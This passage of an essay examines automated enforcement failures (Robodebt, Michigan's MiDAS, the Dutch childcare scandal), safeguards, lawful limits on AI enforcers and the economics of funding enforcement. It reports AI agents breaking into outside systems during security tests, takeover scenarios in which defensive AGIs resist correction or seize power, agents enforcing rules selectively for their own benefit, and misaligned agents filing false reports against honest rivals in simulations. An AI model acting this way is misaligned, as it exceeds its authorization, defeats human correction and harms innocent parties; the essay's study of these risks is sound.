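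The tax records showed what a person earned in a year, but the benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight, so the software spread the annual figure evenly across the year. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system bills her for A$2,600 that she does not owe.

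Averaging income could give the wrong result for anyone with irregular work, so applying it to more people produced more false debts. This problem is different from the false flags that any classifier produces when violations are rare. Checking a few hundred cases against payslips would probably have exposed the fault.

Recipients struggled to correct the mistake. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the debt had arisen and, for some periods, gave no telephone number. The inquiry also heard that the benefits agency had refused to review debts unless people produced payslips or bank statements, which for some would have been years old.

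The government claimed A$1.76 billion from some 526,000 people, according to Bill Shorten, later the minister for government services, though The Independent puts the number of people at more than 440,000. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP News' *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, later found that senior officials had known it was unlawful. BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* reports that this evidence led the victims' lawyers to reopen their settlement.

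Under that first settlement, victims received about A$112 million in 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the court approved another A$475 million on June 23, 2026, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Victims who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 for their money. The government collected A$750 million, had to repay it, and has paid or owes up to A$660 million more.

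Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment insurance. From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS compared workers' claims with their employers' records and could issue a fraud finding without human involvement. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt had done over a year. It also sent questions to online accounts that many former claimants no longer opened, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus interest.

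When the state reviewed these cases, it found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which a person had taken some part. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

In the Netherlands, both software and the way officials applied the law harmed parents who claimed childcare benefits. The tax authority used a risk model to select claims for checking, and a foreign nationality could raise a parent's score. Officials then applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who had forgotten a signature or slightly underpaid her share of the fees might have to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Early estimates put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and later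 counts are higher. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000, which comes to at least €780 million for 26,000 parents.

### What the safeguards cost

Each of these failures suggests a safeguard. A person should check the evidence before the agency accuses anyone. The accused should receive the reasons and have time to answer them. Someone independent should hear appeals. The agency should have to prove the violation, so that missing payslips do not count against the accused.

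None of the four is enough alone. Michigan's figures suggest that involving people helped, but a person who mostly approves what the software proposes will let many errors through. Dutch parents could appeal, but until 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law, so an appeal body has to be able to reject a disproportionate penalty as well as a false accusation.

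The safeguards also take time. The table adds that time to the earlier example, in which an agency with 40,000 staff hours a year used AI to cut each case to 160 hours and punished 250 of 2,000 cheats, or 12.5%. The hours are illustrative.

| Safeguard | Staff time added per case | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second official checks the evidence | 12 hours | None |
| Notice with reasons, and a reply | 8 hours | Four weeks' wait |
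| Appeal, used in one case in ten and taking 100 hours | 10 hours on average | Six months' wait if the firm appeals |
| The agency must prove the violation | None | It drops 5% of true cases |

Each case now takes 190 hours. The agency can complete 210 cases but has to drop about ten, so it punishes 200 cheats, or 10% of all cheats. At that rate, the rival facing a $10 million penalty breaks even. Punishing 250 again would take about 25% more staff.

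However, wrongful fines weaken deterrence, so speed is worth less than it seems if it comes with errors. If an agency without safeguards punishes 12.5% of cheats and wrongly fines 3% of honest firms, cheating raises a firm's expected fine by only $0.95 million. If the careful agency wrongly fines just 0.1% of honest firms, cheating raises the expected fine by $0.99 million. Neither increase is quite enough to deter a rival that gains $1 million by cheating, but the careful agency comes closer and would need to complete only a few more cases a year to deter it.

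The agency can recover some of the rest. Charging interest on unpaid fines removes the profit from appealing only to delay payment. AI can also draft the notice and explain the evidence in plain language, so the safeguards take less work, as accusations do.

### Evidence the enforcer may not take

The lawful manufacturer may not have an AI agent break into the rival's computers to find out what it really paid for its alloy. A capable agent might be able to copy the accounts overnight, but the break-in would be a crime in most countries and would give the rival a genuine complaint of its own. The lawful route is to persuade a court or a customs officer to demand the accounts. That could take a year, during which the rival gains another $1 million and has time to destroy records.

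Deception could be just as quick. An agent might call the rival's bookkeeper, claim to be from her bank and ask about a payment, or promise her a whistleblower award she has no chance of receiving. A constrained actor can't do either. It can tell her truthfully what protection and reward the law offers, and accept a refusal.

Watching everyone would also find more violations, but cameras in every workshop and software that reads every employee's messages would expose the private lives of thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. A sensor in a public river reveals little about anyone's private life. A scrupulous enforcer would start with the narrowest measurement that could settle the question, even though some offences will go unnoticed as a result.

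An AI developer can build part of this restraint into an agent by designing it to follow the law, as Kolt and colleagues propose. Such an agent would refuse to break into a computer even if its owner asked. Kolt and colleagues call compliance with the law a lower bound, since an agent can do plenty of harm lawfully. It is also unclear which country's law the agent should follow. If it works in Germany, runs on an Irish server and collects data about a plant in Texas, each place may have different rules on what it can record. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside organizations' systems during security tests, so an owner cannot assume that an enforcing agent will do only what it is authorized to do.

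### Can lawful AI stop lawless AI?

These limits might make enforcement fail against an opponent more dangerous than a polluter. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. He argued that powerful good AGIs would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from bad ones that nobody controls. In some areas attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust a good AGI enough to let it take the necessary steps, and it may lack the resources. It might also need to prevent bad AGIs from being created at all, which is a much larger task than stopping them one at a time.

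Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The options he thought might work were extreme, and he thought the world was unlikely to adopt them. They included forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, and relying on friendly AGIs that would not let people correct them. The latter would give up much of what makes an aligned AI trustworthy, because its principals could no longer stop it if they had made a mistake.

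*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) describes the legal limits on using a defensive AI. The person or organization that owns it has to obey the law, while a hostile AI can spread to any server it can break into, manipulate people and hire helpers with stolen money. What the defender may do also depends on its legal form. A private security company can do little outside its clients' systems. A police force can act only within its territory and only once somebody breaks a law, so it could not stop an AI that gained power entirely by legal persuasion. An army can act abroad, but may start a war by doing so.

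otto.barten and Martin also considered letting the defensive AI break the law. They thought the public backlash might be so strong that the AI would have to take over the world in order to act even slightly illegally.

The best reply is that obeying the law brings help that a criminal can't get. otto.barten and Martin list money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. A bank will freeze an account for a court, and a hosting company will switch off a server for the police, so the defender doesn't need to break into either. The law-abiding side can also appeal to a majority, as Christiano suggested. An outlaw AI has to steal or buy each of these things and hide how it got them.

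How well this reply works depends mostly on speed and on whether the loser gets another chance. The lawful manufacturer can lose this year's case and bring a better one next year, because the rival's factory, bank account and customs record will still exist. Island Industries won after waiting eight years. But if a hostile AI could do irreversible damage within days, a court that took even a month would act too late. otto.barten and Martin add that a single successful attack, for example with a weapon of mass destruction, could defeat a defence that held everywhere else. They leave open whether attack or defence has the advantage overall.

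Governments could shorten the delay by deciding in advance who may act in an emergency and who will review the action afterwards. A power to disconnect a server on the spot, like the Brazilian officers' power to seize tractors, would speed up lawful defence, but honest companies would need a quick way to recover from mistaken disconnections.

### Laws that nobody expected to enforce fully

Even accurate and lawful detection can make a law harsher in practice, because many legislatures wrote their laws knowing that inspectors would miss most violations. Suppose a state sets a $500 fine for each late entry in a plant's waste records, and inspectors find one late entry in fifty. A plant that is late 40 times a year expects to pay $400. If AI finds every late entry, the same plant owes $20,000, although no legislator has voted for a harsher penalty. To keep the expected total at $400, the state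 would have to cut the fine to $10 per entry.

The False Claims Act's triple damages raise the same question on a larger scale. They make sense if the government catches one evader in three, since evaders then pay back, on average, what they took. If AI catches nearly all of them, deterrence no longer requires the full penalty.

Legal scholars were discussing full enforcement well before AI agents existed. Christina Mulligan's *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008) asked when societies should use technology to enforce a law completely and when they should limit enforcement. Jonathan Zittrain's *The Future of the Internet* (2008) warned that companies could increasingly control devices after selling them. In one of his examples, a judge in a patent dispute ordered a television company to disable video recorders already in its customers' homes. Zittrain argued that when enforcing a law requires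 many people's cooperation, there is some room for doubt about whether the law is right, and that remote control removes that room.

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that governments should deliberately preserve some inefficiency when they automate law enforcement. In a related experiment, members of the same group gave 52 programmers the recorded speeds of one car on an hour-long commute and asked each to write software that issued speeding tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. A speed limit is about as clear as a law can be, yet the programmers had to decide whether a brief excess counted and whether one long stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds. If such software replaced police officers, who make these decisions one driver at a time, a programmer's decisions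 would apply to every driver.

Kolt applies the argument to AI agents that work faster and on a larger scale than any human agency. He thinks perfect enforcement would crush civil disobedience, which people have often used to resist unjust laws. It could also block lawful reform, because people who want to challenge a rule might be punished before a court had heard them.

There is also a good case for strict enforcement. Weak enforcement rarely spares everyone equally, and it may favor people with better lawyers. If officials enforced a bad law against everyone, including the influential, legislators might repeal it sooner. The value of civil disobedience is no reason to tolerate someone who declares half the real price of alloy. The objections to strict enforcement are strongest for minor, ambiguous or contested rules, and weakest where a violator knowingly makes money by harming others.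 A scrupulous enforcer can therefore pursue companies that dump acid without pursuing those that file paperwork late.

### Choosing the law and the target

An enforcer that leaves some violations alone is using discretion, which can be abused. Kolt expects that AI agents may eventually decide for themselves which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. The companies that build them could direct them to enforce laws selectively to suit their business, and an authoritarian government could turn them on its critics. An agent might also favour itself. In one of Kolt's examples, an agent enforces cryptocurrency rules less strictly because it wants to trade online. Many agents will probably run on a few models, so a bias in one model could affect legislation, court decisions and enforcement at once.

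Selective enforcement is hard to detect because every accusation may be true. Suppose an agency punishes ten polluters that all broke the law and all compete with the same company. Only someone who can see the polluters it ignored will notice the pattern.

Carlsmith worries about much more ambitious enforcement, in which society prevents whole kinds of agents from gaining power. He compares it to Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Whoever was in charge would need great foresight and control, even over conflicts within their own system and unplanned changes. They would also have to keep their own values from drifting without stopping all learning and growth. Carlsmith isn't sure this is possible.

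He also points out that people who want more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. That version could be totalitarian, or merely cause stagnation, as when guilds and monopolies keep newcomers out. He still concludes that the best futures would require substantial limits on competition, at least against values like those of his locusts.

How much control is worth accepting depends on what unrestrained competition would destroy. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%. On that view, leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. That is a large loss, but a permanent tyranny might lose more. Enforcing pollution and customs law needs far less control, but it could still become the kind of suppression Carlsmith describes if one firm, or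 a group of them, decided whose violations mattered.

Suppose the lawful manufacturer's AI tests the whole river and finds 30 plants above their discharge limits. One belongs to the rival, two belong to the manufacturer's suppliers, and one is the manufacturer's own, where a valve failed in March. If the AI reports only the rival's plant, the complaint will be accurate and the river will be slightly cleaner, but the manufacturer will have used a public rule selectively to target a competitor.

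To avoid singling out its rival, the manufacturer can choose its criterion before it sees the results and define it by conduct, such as "any plant that exceeds its permit by half on three days in a month." A criterion like "any plant on the east bank with more than 300 workers" may fit only the rival, even though it sounds general. The manufacturer should also publish the criterion where the other plants can read it, because Kolt regards both generality and publicity as features that distinguish law from arbitrary power.

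The manufacturer has to apply the same threshold to its own plant. It should report the failed valve if the criterion covers it, pay any fine, and give the regulator the same access to its own outfall that it wants the regulator to have to the rival's. A firm that objects to this has probably made the rule too strict or has something to hide.

Finally, somebody else should decide which plants to inspect. The manufacturer can send the regulator all 30 names with the readings and let it choose. An outside auditor could check that the AI did not leave any plant off the list or test the rival's stretch of river more often than the rest. The manufacturer may have to pay a fine, lose two cheap suppliers and wait several months while the regulator visits dirtier plants first. But if the rival calls the complaint an attack on a competitor, the manufacturer can show that it reported all 30 plants,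 not only the rival's.

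## Whether constrained actors can afford to enforce

The lawful manufacturer pays for its own water tests, and any fine goes to the state. It could still recover the money if the price of the part rises once its rivals have to treat their waste. Even if the price stays the same, the manufacturer might gain influence relative to its rivals if they lose much more than it spends.

### What the market pays back

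A firm profits from raising its rivals' costs if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Salop and Scheffman showed this in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) for an industry with one dominant firm and many small competitors. When their costs go up, the small firms sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output.

Salop and Scheffman compared raising a rival's costs with predatory pricing. A large firm that sells below cost loses money faster than its smaller victim, and it recovers the loss only if the victim gives up. Raising a rival's costs can increase profits immediately, even if the rival stays in business, and it doesn't require large cash reserves. The lawful manufacturer, which earns $2 a part, could not win a price war against a rival that earns $10, but it might still be able to raise that rival's costs. Salop and Scheffman were describing harmful conduct,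 but the same reasoning applies when a rival's costs rise because it has started to obey the law.

Salop and colleagues worked out how much the price rises in a competitive market. If enforcement raises only the rule-breakers' marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit, their formula becomes

price rise = (1 − σ) × εB × ΔMC / (εS + εD)

σ is the compliant firms' share of output, and ΔMC is the increase in the rule-breakers' marginal cost. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. εB is the elasticity for the rule-breakers' supply, εS for the whole industry's supply, and εD for demand, without its minus sign.

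Suppose compliant firms have 60% of the market, all the elasticities are 1, and enforcement adds $10 to the rule-breakers' marginal cost. The price rises by 0.4 × 1 × $10 / (1 + 1), or $2. The compliant firms gain if enforcement costs them less than $2 per unit they sell. The rule-breakers also receive the higher price, so they lose $8 rather than $10 on each unit they still sell. Customers pay the extra $2, but the earlier price was lower partly because other people were living with the pollution.

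The price rises by only $0.40 if customers can easily buy something else (εD = 9), but by $4 if they buy the same amount at any price. The rise also depends on market share. If compliant firms have 90% of the market, the price rises by only $0.50, because the rule-breakers produce too little to affect it much. If compliant firms have 10%, it rises by $4.50, but they have few units to sell. Their total gain is greatest when they have half the market.

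In the metal-parts example, suppose the rival's 125,000 parts a year are 40% of the market and the lawful manufacturer makes the other 187,500. If the rival has to obey both the pollution and the customs rules, its cost per part rises by $8 and the market price by $1.60, which earns the manufacturer an extra $300,000 a year. Enforcing only the customs rules raises the rival's cost by $2 and the price by $0.40, which earns the manufacturer an extra $75,000 a year. The manufacturer's lawsuit over the customs declarations cost $300,000 and had a 60% chance of success, so the expected gain from the higher price is $45,000 a year. Without an award, the manufacturer would need nearly seven years to recover the cost of the lawsuit.

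Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, added that even firms too small to influence the price can gain when their rivals' costs rise. But such a firm gets only a small part of the benefit. If compliant firms with 60% of the market sell 600,000 units, a $2 price rise brings them $1.2 million, of which a firm selling 60,000 units gets $120,000. A $500,000 investigation would be worth the money for the group, but not for that firm if it paid alone. Salop and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that groups of producers have no trouble sharing costs, which they admitted was extreme.

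### Why a fine may leave the price unchanged

A lump-sum fine doesn't change the cost of making the next part. If the rival pays $1 million for last year's dumping and keeps dumping, each new part still costs it $92, so it has no reason to make fewer parts or charge more. Salop and colleagues found that the price depends on the cost of marginal units, the ones that producers would stop making first if the price fell. Raising the cost of other units reduces rivals' profits without raising the price.

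By contrast, a penalty that grows with output raises the expected cost of each part, as when an importer expects to pay triple the missing duty on some of its shipments of alloy. Compliance also raises the cost of each part, since treating the acid adds $6. The lawful manufacturer should therefore care more about whether the rival starts treating its waste than about the size of the fine, although a large fine may persuade the rival to start.

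A fixed cost can still affect the price by reducing the number of firms. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm may profit from raising everyone's fixed costs, including its own, if this drives out a competitor or keeps one from entering. Suppose two firms each earn $11 million before fixed costs of $8 million, and either would earn $25 million alone. If one of them pushes both firms' fixed costs just above $11 million, the other leaves, and the survivor makes nearly $14 million instead of $3 million.

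If the rival leaves the market, the survivor's customers face a monopoly, so a constrained actor should not aim to drive it out. One of the methods Hviid and Olczak list is vexatious litigation, which is meant to burden the defendant rather than right a wrong. A fine for past dumping might not drive the rival out anyway. Hviid and Olczak's model concerns costs that a firm avoids by leaving the market, but the rival owes the fine whether it stays or leaves. It has to close only if it can neither pay the fine nor borrow the money.

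### How enforcement changes shares of influence

An actor that cares about the long run may want a larger share of all the wealth and power, and not just higher profits. Let total wealth be 1 and let the payer, the actor that pays for enforcement, own a share *s* of it. The payer spends *c* and its rivals lose *b*. If nobody in the competition receives either sum, the payer's new share is

(s − c) / (1 − c − b)

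This is larger than *s* if s − c > s − sc − sb, which simplifies to

b/c > (1 − s)/s

The return ratio, b/c, is what rule-breakers lose for each dollar spent on enforcement. A payer with 1% of all wealth gains share only if each dollar it spends costs its rivals more than $99, while a payer with 90% needs to cost them only about 11 cents. If the 99% of humanity's resources in Christiano's example belonged to a single actor, it would gain share as long as each dollar it spent cost the unaligned AI more than about a cent. If they were split equally among 99 actors, any one that paid alone would need a return of more than $99 per dollar.

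The condition is easier to meet if the money rivals lose goes to the coalition that paid for enforcement, for instance through damages or customers who switch to it. If the coalition spends *c* and recovers *b*, its share of wealth becomes (s − c + b)/(1 − c), which is larger than *s* if b/c > 1 − s. A coalition with 1% of all wealth must therefore recover just over 99 cents of each dollar it spends to increase its share.

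A bounty falls between these cases. If the payer receives an award of *a* out of the rivals' total loss *b*, its share rises when

a + b × s/(1 − s) > c

If the award alone exceeds the cost, this condition holds for a payer of any size. Island Industries, for example, was due an award worth more than twice its lawyers' fees and costs. The table shows the return ratio a payer needs. The middle column is based on an award of a quarter of the recovery, as in some qui tam suits.

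| Payer's share of all wealth | Payer receives nothing | Payer receives a quarter of the rivals' loss | Payer receives all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 3.8 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.8 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Awards therefore matter most to small actors. Auditing high earners brings in more than $12 in extra tax revenue for each dollar spent, which gives some idea of what good enforcement can achieve. A private actor that paid for enforcement with the same return, but received no award, would increase its share of all wealth only if it already held more than about 8%.

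### The free-rider problem in numbers

Suppose total wealth is $1 billion. A small lawful firm has $10 million, other lawful firms have $890 million, and rule-breakers have $100 million. The small firm spends $1 million on an investigation that costs the rule-breakers $5 million. Lawful firms' combined share of wealth rises from 90% to 90.4%, but the small firm's own share falls from 1% to 0.91%. The other lawful firms gain about half a percentage point without paying anything.

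This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone gains when cheats are punished but each would rather someone else paid for it. If all the lawful firms had split the $1 million in proportion to their wealth, the small firm would have paid about $11,000 and its share would have risen slightly, but each firm would still have done better by letting the others pay.

Cheaper enforcement could solve the problem without any agreement. If AI cut the investigation's cost from $1 million to $50,000, the return ratio would rise from 5 to 100, and the small firm would gain share even if it paid alone. This assumes the rule-breakers don't use AI to hide more effectively, which would reduce *b*.

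A larger share of wealth isn't always worth the expense. If lawful firms had $900 million and their rivals had $100 million, the lawful firms could spend $90 million to destroy $10 million of their rivals' wealth and still own 90% of what remained, but a tenth of the combined wealth would be gone. Such spending might make sense in a struggle over the long-run future, where a rival's gain could be permanent, but it would make little sense in a dispute over metal parts.

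Enforcement also has an opportunity cost, because the payer could have invested the money. If the money could earn *r* a year and rivals' loss comes *T* years later, the cost by then is c(1 + r)^T. At 15% a year, an eight-year wait like Island's triples the required return ratio, from 99 to 303 for a payer with a 1% share and from 0.11 to 0.34 for one with 90%. The manufacturer's $300,000 customs suit has an expected award of $480,000. If the manufacturer pays the whole cost at the start, the award must arrive within a little over three years to beat investing the money at 15%.

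Early enforcement raises *b* because a deterred rule-breaker has no illegal gain to reinvest. A method that deters violations early can therefore be worth more than one that leads to larger judgments later.

### Experiments on paying for punishment

Economists study this problem with public goods games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a common version in which four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Each token that a player puts into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. The group receives 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor gets only 0.4 and would have earned more by keeping the token. People typically contribute about half their tokens at first and less as the game continues.

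In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce each other's earnings and found that this sustained cooperation. Many people punish free riders even though it costs them money and the rest of the group shares the benefit. A purely selfish player would leave the punishing to someone else, so real groups may do better than the share conditions suggest.

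Players can also set up an institution to punish for them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, distinguish peer punishment, in which individuals fine those who exploited them, from pool punishment, in which players pay into a common fund for sanctions. Toshio Yamagishi tested a fund of this kind, to which group members could choose whether to contribute, in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986). An industry association that hires investigators works much the same way.

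A voluntary fund for punishing rule-breakers can have free riders too. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Does the order of punishment matter?*, report that people who let others pay for punishment reduce cooperation, and that earlier studies considered it critical for the fund to punish these free riders as well. In computer simulations, the fund prevails over individual punishers when it also sanctions them. If nobody does, individual punishers prevail, but cooperation keeps breaking down and has to start again.

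Players often accept a system of sanctions once they have seen the alternative. In an experiment reported in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), players could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Many initially chose the group without them, but by the end about 93% had joined the group with sanctions.

Punishment can also fall on the wrong people. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) showed that in some places low contributors punished those who gave more. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) found that in Southern Europe this undermined cooperation in the standard public goods game. But when the lowest contribution determined what everyone received, sanctions worked well and players punished less. Enforcement may therefore be easier where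 one cheat can harm everyone, as when a single contaminated shipment ruins the reputation of a whole region's food.

Errors make enforcement even harder to afford. *The cost of noise* reports online experiments in which the outcome of punishment was uncertain. Players spent more on punishing, but more of the punishment fell on cooperators, and cooperation did not improve. Players lost money from both the punishment itself and lower contributions. This is another reason for a coalition that funds AI detection to spend on making it more accurate before expanding it.

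### When AI agents pay for enforcement

Tests with AI agents raise doubts about how well they would manage such a system. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven language-model agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Agents in the first group received 20 extra tokens, and could spend one token to take three from another agent or to give another agent one.

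The share conditions explain why an agent might not want to punish. If all seven agents start with the same wealth, each has a seventh of the total, and a lone punisher needs a return ratio above 6 to gain share. Punishment offers only 3, so the punisher loses share. If two agents split the cost, they need a ratio above only 2.5, so both gain share. Punishment may also benefit them later if the target contributes more, since an extra ten tokens a round in the pot would bring each of the seven about 2.3 tokens.

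Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in Gürerk's experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed an average of 5.4, and 69% of its decisions counted as free riding. The other reasoning models also contributed less than most of the conventional ones.

Even the cooperative models seldom punished. People in the comparison experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. None of the models reached a ratio of 1, and GPT-4o never punished. Rewards were enough in these groups, but they might not restrain a rival that gains more from cheating than others would pay it to stop. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of the nine played only once, so the results may not describe current systems.

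Teo tested smaller models from the Qwen 2.5 family. Their contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds, whereas people's fell. The models also did not switch to free riding in a round known to be the last. Teo concludes that the models don't revise their beliefs about the other players during a game. If so, a punishment that works on people by changing what they expect might have less effect on such agents.

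Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied false reports, a more direct threat to private enforcement. They simulated markets in which half the agents followed the rules and half were misaligned. Any agent could report another, and a single report removed its target immediately. Agents competed to market products on social media in one simulation and to run the most popular chatbot in another. Misaligned agents filed false reports against honest competitors, and the system removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones.

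The researchers had trained some of these misaligned agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these markets, without telling them to abuse the reporting system. In a third simulation, where agents fished from the same lake, agents trained this way reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' interests. A fishing agent loses fish when anyone overfishes, so it benefits from reporting the real offender, whereas a marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, honest or not. Agents told to win at all costs filed many false reports even when fishing.

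Their remedy is to track how reliable each agent's reports have been and to increase the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best system removed half as many honest agents as the simple one while removing dishonest agents at the same rate. An industry fund could do something similar by giving less weight to firms whose past complaints had failed. The fund would need someone independent to judge those complaints, which another language model did in the simulations.

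### Whether honest firms gained from bribery enforcement

The enforcement of American bribery law offers a test outside the laboratory. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020, *Policeman for the World*) studied what happened after the United States began to prosecute many more companies under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The country had won only 53 cases between 1977 and 2004, almost none against foreign firms. Over the next 15 years it brought more than 300 prosecutions, over a third of them against foreign firms.

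When the law applied mainly to American companies, it may have helped their rivals. Some earlier studies found that American firms lost business in corrupt countries to foreign firms, though others found no clear effect. Christensen and colleagues also cite a 2017 study of Britain's bribery law by Zeume, who found that British firms operating in corrupt countries lost value, while their competitors without British connections gained value.

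The increase in prosecutions after 2004 had a more even effect. Investment by OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, in high-corruption countries fell by about 2.9% relative to the investing countries' GDP. American firms did not cut back more than firms from other members. On average, countries outside the OECD did not make up the difference, although some that already invested in these places invested more.

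In the same study, foreign firms that American prosecutors could reach cut their capital spending in high-corruption countries by about 16% more than foreign firms they couldn't reach. This is stronger evidence that enforcement caused the cuts, because other events of the mid-2000s would probably have affected both groups.

These findings suggest that wider enforcement can remove a disadvantage, but they don't show that honest firms were better off overall, because the study measures investment, not the profits of firms that refused to pay bribes. Enforcement also raised costs for honest companies. Firms subject to the law spent about 43 more days examining businesses they planned to buy in corrupt countries, whether or not they had ever bribed anyone. Under Salop and Scheffman's condition, an honest firm gains only if it wins enough extra business, or a high enough price, to cover such costs.

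Other people may have gained more. *Reversing the Resource Curse* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2024) examined African communities near mines and other extraction sites owned by companies that the bribery law affected. After enforcement increased, night-time light, a rough measure of economic activity, rose by 15% within 10 kilometres of these sites and by 5% within 25 kilometres. More people also had paid jobs.

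The Regulatory Review's *U.S. Foreign Anti-Corruption Regulation Spurs Economic Growth* reports that the researchers attributed the growth mostly to existing owners changing how they operated, so honest newcomers were probably not the main cause. That is good for the communities and the law, but a competitor that hoped to replace the bribe-payers would have gained little, because they stayed and behaved better.

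### Paying alone, together or through the state

A constrained actor that pays for enforcement by itself can choose the case and act quickly. In the $1 billion example, where each dollar of enforcement costs rule-breakers $5, an actor that receives no bounty or damages must hold more than a sixth of all wealth to increase its share. Paying alone therefore suits large firms, and small ones that can expect a bounty or damages larger than their costs. It can also suit a firm that sells a large part of an industry's output, because that firm receives much of the extra revenue from any price rise.

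A coalition has to reach the same threshold, but it does not need to include every lawful firm. If firms with 30% of all wealth pay for the investigation together, they gain share even if the other lawful firms contribute nothing. Each member would gain slightly more by leaving, as long as the rest continued to pay. But once the coalition holds only about a sixth of all wealth, another departure would make the investigation unprofitable for those who remain, so a member that expects its departure to end the investigation has a reason to stay.

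Firms could promise to pay only if enough others sign. A coalition could also reserve some benefits for members, such as legal advice or access to its river sensors, which would penalize free riders without fining them. But because its members are competitors, they would have to avoid discussing prices at meetings.

The state can solve the free-rider problem by making everyone pay. If it funds the $1 million investigation with a tax in proportion to wealth, the small firm pays $10,000 and the rule-breakers pay $100,000. This tax leaves each firm's share of total wealth unchanged, so any loss the rule-breakers then suffer raises every lawful firm's share. If the $5 million they lose goes to the treasury as fines, taxpayers also get back more than they spent.

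A state that enforces only against its own companies may help their foreign rivals. Perlman and Sykes (2017), in *The Political Economy of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, discuss the complaint that bribery enforcement mainly benefits foreign competitors of American firms, and ask why enforcement increased so much if that is true. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, documents that the American government deliberately enforced the law weakly while it sought an agreement to bind other countries. On her account, the government understood that enforcing alone would put American firms at a disadvantage.

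Public enforcement also depends on citizens who demand it. In an experiment by Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, players could build a system of sanctions through civic engagement, and they kept doing so at high levels when the cost was low compared with the benefit. But voting, attending hearings and pressing legislators to fund inspectors take time and benefit everyone, so people are tempted to leave them to others too.

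Pressing for enforcement can cost much less than enforcement itself. If the small firm is certain to persuade legislators to fund the $1 million investigation by spending $50,000, its spending has a return ratio of 100 and its share of wealth rises. With a one-in-three chance of success, the ratio falls to about 33, and the firm would need nearly 3% of all wealth, instead of 1%, for its share to rise. It could reach that threshold jointly with two firms of its own size by splitting the bill.
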